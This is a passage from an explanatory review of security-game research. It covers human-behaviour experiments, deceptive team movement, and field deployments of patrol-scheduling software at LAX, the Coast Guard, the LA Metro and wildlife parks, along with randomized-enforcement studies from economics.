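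The experts made slightly fewer mistakes than the online workers. Under ordinary quantal response, the best estimate of $\lambda$ was 0.91 for the experts and 0.77 for the workers. When the expected payoffs of two targets differ by one point, a player with $\lambda = 0.77$ picks the better one 68% of the time, and a player with $\lambda = 0.91$ picks it 71% of the time. Against the experts, the new policy beat the strong Stackelberg policy on all 22 sets, 19 of them significantly, even though its weights came from online workers.

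### Attackers who come back

In the games described so far, the attacker makes a single choice. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) suggests that this is why equilibrium policies do better in security games than in negotiation, where people have many chances to depart from the theory. When Kraus's group had a program negotiate a fishing dispute using its equilibrium strategy, the program never compromised, people became frustrated with it, and the talks often ended without agreement. Attackers who strike repeatedly may also be harder to predict.

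In *A Game of Thrones* (2015), Kar, Fang and colleagues followed the same players over five rounds of a poaching game. Each player chose one of 25 squares in a wildlife park to set a snare, while nine rangers each protected one square. A coloured map showed the probability that each square was protected. The defender used a maximin strategy in the first round. Before each later round, it fitted a model to the players' choices so far and calculated a new policy.

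Each version of the game took an average of 2.3 weeks. Between 42 and 49 people started each one, and on average 38 finished all five rounds. The researchers kept people in the study by sending reminders and paying a bonus of $2.50 for completing it, on top of 50 cents a round and a reward for playing well.

In the first round, 48 players avoided the most heavily guarded squares and chose among those with moderate to very low cover. The weighted-features model of Nguyen and colleagues could not describe this pattern because it treats the effect of coverage as a straight line. Fitted to these choices, it gave coverage a weight of +2.88, implying that poachers preferred squares with more rangers. Kar and colleagues prove that when this weight is positive, the model's best policy for the defender is a fixed deployment. A defender that followed the model would therefore have stopped randomizing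 and shown every poacher which squares had no rangers.

Their own model uses a curve instead of a straight line to represent how people perceive probabilities. It also accounts for whether a player's earlier attacks succeeded, since players adapted to success and failure, and for how similar untried squares are to those the player has tried. It did better than the existing models in every round, most clearly in the early ones. Some models designed for single games outperformed newer ones designed for repeated play.

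All the first-round choices were responses to one policy, so they gave little evidence of how people would respond to a different one. More players would not have solved this problem in the early rounds. A ranger service that waits for better data may lose animals it cannot replace.

### Observers who guess where a team is going

Chen and colleagues tested a different kind of human error. Their participants watched a team move across a map and guessed which two of three goals it was heading for, but did not attack. The study recruited 320 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and analysed the answers of the 317 who did not withdraw their consent.

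The eight conditions combined four ways of moving with instructions that either did or did not warn about deception. The team moved efficiently towards its true goals, moved efficiently towards the decoy goals, exaggerated, or kept its movements ambiguous, following policies calculated in advance. The researchers showed each participant five sample paths from only one condition, revealing them in stages at steps 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20.

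At each stage, observers named two goals and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They earned points equal to that rating if both goals were right, earned half as many if one was right, and lost points equal to the rating if both were wrong. A lower score meant that the team had deceived the observer more successfully.

Both deceptive policies lowered scores compared with efficient movement towards the true goals, especially before step 16. Exaggeration lowered them more than ambiguity did. By the last stage, the paths had reached or nearly reached the goals and most people guessed correctly, so deception hid the team's destination only temporarily.

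Warning people about deception had no consistent effect. The equilibrium defender in the games studied by Rostobaya and colleagues does discount obvious feints, but it knows how often and in what way the attacker bluffs. The participants knew only that the team might be deceiving them. Such a general warning may make people suspicious without telling them which way to correct their guesses.

People also guessed better when an efficient team was heading for the nearer pair of goals. Those goals were on the right of the screen, so participants might have found them easier to click. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with 315 people and the map reversed, and found a similar pattern. They conclude that observers favour nearby goals. They also mention that the efficient routes to the farther goals stayed ambiguous for longer, which could explain the result because even an unbiased observer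 would find those routes harder to read.

The study used only one map and one pair of possible allocations. Participants had no chance to learn from earlier deceptions by the same team and did not have to act on their guesses. An observer who must commit guards early would suffer more from a wrong first impression than one who can wait until step 16.

### Adversaries with more skill or better tools

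An online player who risks a few cents differs greatly from an attacker who risks prison or death and may prepare for months. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that their methods rely on features of human decision-making found in many other studies. The intelligence experts provide the best evidence for this view, but they were still playing for points in a game that displayed the probabilities, and 27 people from one unit cannot represent attackers in general. Kraus also reports that models of human error help defenders against both novices and experts, but cites the same experiments.

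A more serious difficulty is that attackers can use software. To best-respond in the game with eight doors, an attacker must compute eight expected payoffs and pick the largest. A short program can do this without error, so the experiments with people are no reason to expect mistakes from an attacker that uses one. The tuned policy for the three targets shows the risk of relying on mistakes. It loses 0.97 against an adversary with the experts' $\lambda$ of 0.91, slightly less than the optimal policy loses. But it loses more than the optimal policy once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.1, and it loses 1.29 against a perfect best response.

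A defender can also choose a policy between the two extremes. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with settings close to the standard equilibrium and adjusting them as evidence about the attackers accumulates. In the three-target example, coverage halfway between the optimal and tuned policies keeps about three quarters of the gain against a quantal-response adversary with $\lambda = 0.55$, and halves the extra loss against one that best-responds.

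An attacker that knows the defender adjusts to evidence can mislead it by choosing badly on purpose. Gan and colleagues study attackers that respond as if they had different payoffs, so that the defender learns the wrong ones. An attacker with only one strike has little reason to do this, but a poacher who returns every week might give up a few snares to draw the rangers away from the best part of the park.

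## Security schedules in use and field trials of unpredictable enforcement

Since 2007, security agencies and wildlife parks have planned patrols with software from research on security games. The best-known systems are ARMOR, IRIS, PROTECT, TRUSTS and PAWS, which all came from projects led by the computer scientist Milind Tambe. Police officers, air marshals, boat crews and rangers carried out the patrols without autonomous teams, so the results are evidence about how to allocate a small force, but not about whether robots could follow the plan.

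| System | Users | What the software chose | Main field evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police, from 2007 | Roads for checkpoints and terminals for dog teams | Weapons and drugs found; expert reviews |
| IRIS | US air marshals, from 2009 | International flights to protect | Unpublished internal evaluation |
| PROTECT | US Coast Guard, from 2011 | Start times, routes and activities of boat patrols | Patrol records; mock attackers' opinions |
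| TRUSTS | Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, trial in 2013 | Trains and stations for fare inspections | 21-day comparison with another random schedule |
| PAWS | Rangers in Uganda, Cambodia and elsewhere | Areas where poaching is likely | Signs of poaching in areas of high and low predicted risk |

In 2016, Kraus described ARMOR, IRIS and PROTECT as still deployed, with PROTECT in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports, but the agencies may have stopped using them since. PAWS became more widely available in 2020, when its developers added it to SMART, a program that parks around the world already used to log patrols. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) reported the release. Far fewer parks may rely on the predictions than have the software.

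### Checkpoints and dog teams at Los Angeles airport

Before ARMOR, the police at Los Angeles International Airport set up one vehicle checkpoint a day and left it in place all day. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that the checkpoint moved through a fixed, repeating sequence of roads. The sequence did not depend on which roads led to more important targets. An attacker who had recorded one full cycle would have known the checkpoint's location on any later day.

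From August 2007, ARMOR chose checkpoint locations by weighted random selection and moved the checkpoints during the day. From November, it also assigned dog teams to terminals. The weights depended on traffic, the damage an attack could do, and several types of attacker with different aims and resources.

Officers could override the software by requiring or forbidding a checkpoint. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, gives an example with two checkpoints to place on three roads, A, B and C. The policy places them on A and B 70% of the time, on A and C 15%, and on B and C 15%. If an officer forbids checkpoints on C, only the A and B deployment is left, so the schedule is no longer random. The software therefore warned users when their changes conflicted with the policy. According to Taylor and colleagues, users did not change the schedules in practice.

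Pita and colleagues also published how often the police used each of five checkpoints during one shift over two weeks. The second checkpoint's share of placements rose from about 5% in the first week to 24% in the next, and the fourth's rose from zero to 14%. These percentages correspond to 21 placements a week, so the second checkpoint went from one placement to five. Chance alone could produce this variation even if the policy stayed the same. The figures show that the police had stopped using a simple rotation, but they do not measure how attackers responded.

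Most of the early evidence for ARMOR came from calculations. For one day's dog patrols, the police's expected payoff in the game model was 1.37 with three teams on ARMOR's schedule, compared with −1.47 with six teams spread evenly at random. Weighting makes a similar difference in the three-target example, where two agents covering the targets equally do no better than one using the best probabilities. But the airport calculation assumes the same attackers that ARMOR planned for, so ARMOR was bound to do at least as well as an even spread of the same number of teams.

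Taylor and colleagues varied some of those assumptions. When they quadrupled the loss from every successful attack, the best policy for one or three checkpoints did not change. The expected payoff from dog patrols also changed little when attackers broke ties at random or against the police. Strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that an indifferent attacker breaks ties in the police's favor, but this assumption seems to have mattered little at this airport, at least with the payoffs the police supplied.

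Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008) reported that by January 2008 officers had recovered three firearms and stopped three cars carrying drugs. In January 2009, seven stops turned up firearms, including 22 guns in one car or group of cars. Officers at checkpoints detected 30 drug offences in 2008, compared with four over a period of more than 15 months before ARMOR.

These figures do not show how much of the increase came from the new schedule. Taylor and colleagues note that a larger security budget allowed the police to run several checkpoints at once, where they had previously run one. More checkpoints would find more drugs and guns even if the police chose the roads badly. Finds per car inspected would be a fairer comparison, though that rate could still change with traffic or with how thoroughly officers searched. Pita and colleagues say that the arrests did not come from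 a controlled experiment.

Senior airport police officers praised ARMOR, and a review by Israeli transport-security experts called it a key component of the airport's defences. But a schedule can only distribute the checks that staff have time to make. Police Magazine's *L.A. Airport Remains Vulnerable to Truck and Car Bombs* reported that in June 2010 an association of airport officers warned that staff cuts had left the central terminal area thinly covered and that random vehicle checks had become less frequent in the preceding months.

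### Air marshals and Coast Guard patrols

IRIS schedules a limited number of air marshals over thousands of flights a day. An and Tambe date its use on international flights to October 2009. The air marshal service evaluated the system internally but did not publish the details. In a simulation with a week of real flights and invented payoffs, choosing schedules uniformly at random did 19% worse than IRIS's method in the largest region. As at the airport, the simulated attacker behaved the way the method assumed.

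PROTECT accounts for attackers' mistakes by using the quantal-response model from the experiments with human players. The Coast Guard began using it in Boston in April 2011. According to Defense Media Network, planners divided the port into nine patrol areas, and the software produced a 60-day pilot schedule. For each patrol, the schedule specified the starting time, the areas to visit, their order, and whether the crew should question people, observe or pass through.

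The pilot also showed how easily people mistake randomness for a fault. One user noticed that no patrol in the 60 days began at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. and asked whether something was wrong. If every starting hour is equally likely, the chance that a particular hour never comes up in 60 draws is

$$\left(\tfrac{23}{24}\right)^{60}\approx 0.08 .$$

With 24 possible start hours, about two should be missing on average. If the Coast Guard had required every hour to appear, an observer late in the pilot could have used the hours that had not yet appeared to predict when some of the remaining patrols would begin.

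Coast Guard records show that before PROTECT, crews made few patrols on one day of the week and many on another, and the areas they visited most often varied from day to day. Afterwards, the weekly pattern disappeared, and crews consistently visited more valuable areas more often than less valuable ones. The records show that crews roughly followed the intended policy, but they can't show whether it deterred an attack.

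The Coast Guard also asked a team of mock attackers to assess the port before and after the change. The team judged that the patrols had become a better deterrent. Boat crews reported some illicit activity after the system began, but no reports were documented before then. The Coast Guard did not add boats, so extra resources cannot explain the new reports, though they might explain the results at the airport. But crews received better guidance on how to patrol, which may have made them more observant or more likely to file reports.

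### Why rare attacks make evaluation hard

Suppose an airport has a 2% chance of a serious attack each year, and a new schedule halves it. The chance of ten years without an attack is about 82% under the old schedule and 90% under the new one. Ten years without an attack is therefore only slight evidence that the new schedule works, even if it does halve the risk.

Deterrence makes the problem worse because nobody can count the attacks that people decided not to make. If officers find fewer guns, the schedule may have deterred people from carrying them, or the guns may be getting through on other roads. Taylor and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many weapons have passed ARMOR's checkpoints undetected.

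An agency could switch the schedule on and off and compare the results, but Taylor and colleagues consider this impractical at best and unethical at worst. The comparison might also be unfair, because an attacker who watched for several weeks would see and respond to a mixture of the two schedules. Realistic tests with mock attackers are expensive and hard to repeat. They can also be dangerous, because security staff who do not know about the test may respond with force.

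Taylor and colleagues suggest comparing the number of suspects stopped at checkpoints with the number stopped by other security measures over time. If checkpoint stops rose after ARMOR began while the other numbers stayed level, a general increase in crime would be a less likely explanation for the rise. Researchers could not make this comparison because the airport treated the statistics as sensitive. The comparison would also not rule out the effect of a larger checkpoint budget.

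Whether a security schedule succeeds also depends on whose safety is measured. If ARMOR drives an attacker to another city, Taylor and colleagues count that as a success for the airport, since the airport adopted the software to protect itself, but a government responsible for both cities might see no improvement.

Experts can find obvious weaknesses in a schedule, and patrol records can reveal patterns that an attacker could exploit, but neither shows how the schedule performs against real opponents. Fare evasion and poaching happen often enough for researchers to count incidents, and researchers have run trials in which officers or rangers did not know which schedule or risk level they had been given. This makes it less likely that staff worked harder to help the new method succeed.

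### Fare inspections on the Los Angeles Metro

At the time of the trial, passengers could board Los Angeles Metro trains without passing through a ticket barrier. An and Tambe report about 300,000 riders a day and an estimated $5.6 million a year in lost fares. TRUSTS chose where officers should inspect tickets to maximize total revenue from fares and fines.

Officers could not follow the first schedules because late trains and medical emergencies constantly interrupted their patrols, according to *AI for Social Impact* (2020). The researchers therefore replaced each fixed itinerary with a policy that gives the probability of each possible next action at every station and time. An officer who fell behind could use a smartphone app to get a new schedule starting from the current location.

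In simulations by Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, delays reduced revenue most when there were few officers. Raising the chance of a delay from zero to 25% reduced revenue by 13.2% at a low level of enforcement, but by only 0.4% at a high level. A small team may therefore gain more from a plan that still works after a delay than from a better allocation that it cannot carry out once delayed.

The field trial took place on the Blue Line, which has 22 stations, over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Each day, a team of two officers patrolled for up to two hours. They used TRUSTS schedules on 11 days, for 855 minutes in total, and a uniform random policy on 10 days, for 765 minutes. The uniform policy gave every available action the same probability. The officers did not know which of the two they were following.

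| Average per 30 minutes | TRUSTS | Uniform random |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Warnings | 10.42 | 6.48 |
| Citations | 5.03 | 3.07 |
| All captures | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Captures per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |

Officers on TRUSTS schedules caught 63% more fare evaders, a statistically significant difference. But they also checked 59% more passengers, and the share without a valid ticket was almost the same. Nearly all the gain came from sending officers where there were more people to check. Delle Fave and colleagues designed the schedules to favour busy trains and stations, so this result supports the model of passenger traffic.

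The trial compared two random policies, one with weighted probabilities and one with equal probabilities, so it does not show that randomness helped. A fixed schedule that always sent officers to the busiest stations might have caught even more people during the trial. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not have time to test it. After interruptions had made deterministic schedules fail, the Sheriff's Department had also asked the researchers to stop testing them.

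Passengers also had too little time to learn the policy. Officers patrolled for at most two hours a day, and passengers saw both kinds of schedule on different days. Delle Fave and colleagues therefore treat the trial as a test of a maximin strategy, which does not depend on anyone observing the patrols. In a zero-sum game like this one, that strategy is the same as the full-knowledge policy.

Officers improved the uniform schedules on eight of the ten days by using the app to move from a location they considered unproductive to a better one. They never did this with the TRUSTS schedules, which suggests that they found those more sensible. Delays caused 18 changes with TRUSTS and 16 with the uniform policy, so differences in interruptions probably do not explain the result.

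The statistical test treated each half-hour of patrol as an independent observation. Delle Fave and colleagues justify this on the grounds that officers checked different passengers at different places. But half-hours on the same day shared the same officers, weather and conditions on the line. With only 21 days, the evidence is less precise than the number of passengers suggests.

A longer trial would also need a different measure of success. If people begin buying tickets because inspections are harder to avoid, officers could catch fewer fare evaders even as revenue rises. The trial recorded warnings, citations and arrests, but not whether more people paid.

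The same project ran a counter-terrorism exercise in which 80 officers in 23 teams covered ten stations. *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) compared three hours of patrols planned by people with three hours planned by software. Every half hour, observers answered 12 questions about security at each station, and they rated the software's schedules higher on 11 of them. However, the human schedules always came first, so officers and observers had more practice by the time the software's schedules began. Nobody attempted an attack, and the questions measured how secure the stations looked.

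### Wildlife rangers and predicted poaching

PAWS predicts where poachers are likely to go, a step that comes before randomizing patrols. It learns from past patrol records, including where rangers went, how long they stayed and what they found. *AI for Social Impact* describes an eight-month field test in 27 areas. Rangers found about ten times as many snares per kilometre where PAWS predicted a high threat as where it predicted a low one.

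Counting snares per kilometre matters because rangers usually find more when they search an area for longer. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) describes a later test at Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, in which researchers classed blocks of two by two kilometres as low, medium or high risk without telling the rangers which was which. The rangers still spent more effort in the high-risk blocks than in the low-risk ones, which could distort a comparison of raw counts. In both periods of the test, they found the most signs of poaching in the high-risk blocks and the fewest in the low-risk ones.

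The unequal effort also suggests that rangers may already have known, or seen on arrival, which areas were more promising. PAWS could still direct them to unfamiliar parts of a large park, but its value depends on how much it adds to their own judgement. A trial comparing areas chosen by PAWS with areas chosen by experienced rangers would measure this more directly. SMART describes another field test, in a reserve in Belize, where PAWS used years of patrol records to predict illegal activity on a grid of one-kilometre squares.

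These tests support the predictions but do not show that unpredictable patrols work. Finding more snares in high-risk areas does not mean that poaching fell, and a park that always sends its rangers to the predicted hotspots gives poachers a reason to move. In Kar and colleagues' online poaching game, players adapted to the success or failure of their earlier attacks. A park therefore needs to sometimes patrol areas with low predicted risk, both to discourage poachers from moving there and to find out if they do.

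### Enforcement against people who learn the schedule

None of these trials compared a predictable schedule with an unpredictable one for long enough for people to adapt. Economists have come closer in studies of drunk drivers, fish sellers and air pollution. They measured their main results using road accidents, undercover shoppers and satellites, so those results do not depend only on whom inspectors catch.

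#### Police checkpoints in Rajasthan

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo, Keniston and Singh, 2019) reports a randomized trial of checkpoints for drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Some police stations kept their checkpoint at the location they considered best, while others rotated it among three locations. The researchers also varied how intensively stations ran the checks.

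Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. Drivers who know that the police always use the same road can take another, but a rotating checkpoint may be on any of three roads.

This is strong evidence for rotation, because the researchers assigned the schedules at random and measured a harm that the police wanted to prevent. It is less clear how much of the benefit came from unpredictability, because rotation also brought enforcement to two more locations, and drivers there might have become more cautious even if they had known the timetable. Including stations that announced their rotation would have helped to separate these effects. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, but they may still have had some effect.

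Banerjee and colleagues used the data to fit a model in which a driver repeatedly chooses a route and learns about enforcement from experience. They found that drivers learned and changed their behaviour. If drivers learn slowly, the police can gain at first by concentrating on the best location, then move once drivers begin to avoid it. This agrees with the theory of limited surveillance, where a fixed deployment stops working once the adversary has observed it for long enough.

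#### Fish inspections in Chile

Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, each September to protect it while it breeds. In *Slippery Fish* (2021), Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak randomly varied how often inspectors visited vendors and whether the visits followed a predictable schedule. Mystery shoppers then tried to buy hake, which revealed sales that vendors would have hidden from an inspector.

Inspections were more effective when they were unpredictable and, more surprisingly, when they were less frequent. Each visit gave vendors another chance to learn how the inspections worked and what they could get away with. Some kept fish on ice and passed it off as stock from before the ban, so they could go on selling it even during a surprise inspection.

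Vendors were therefore learning how to get through inspections as well as when to expect them. In most security games, a guard who arrives in time stops the attack, and extra coverage can only help. Here, an inspection could fail because the vendor had a good excuse, and more inspections gave vendors more practice at making it. An unpredictable visit does little good if the inspector cannot tell legal fish from illegal fish. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also found that a consumer information campaign was almost as cost-effective as enforcement, and the government later expanded the campaign.

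#### Air monitoring on known days

Many air-quality monitors in the United States have operated only one day in six, on a schedule published in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements to compare the air near these monitors on days when they ran and days when they did not. Pollution was about 1.6% higher on unmonitored days.

An ordinary weekly cycle of traffic or factory work could not easily produce this difference, because a six-day schedule falls on a different weekday each time and covers all seven equally often over 42 days. There is also no obvious reason for the weather to follow the same schedule. The difference was larger when pollution was high and an area was at greater risk of breaking federal standards, which is when a temporary reduction would help the area most.

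Cities were also more likely to issue air-quality warnings on monitored days. This suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions, although it does not identify every polluter involved. The effect may be small on average because many sources of pollution, such as heating and most traffic, cannot easily change from one day to the next. If air is 1.6% dirtier on the five unmonitored days out of every six, readings from the sixth day understate the average by about 1.3%.

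Zou's study shows that people exploited a known schedule, but it did not randomize the monitoring days, so it did not measure how much an unpredictable schedule would help. Daily monitoring would remove the unwatched days. Random monitoring would be cheaper but would work only if the people able to reduce pollution did not learn each monitoring day in advance.
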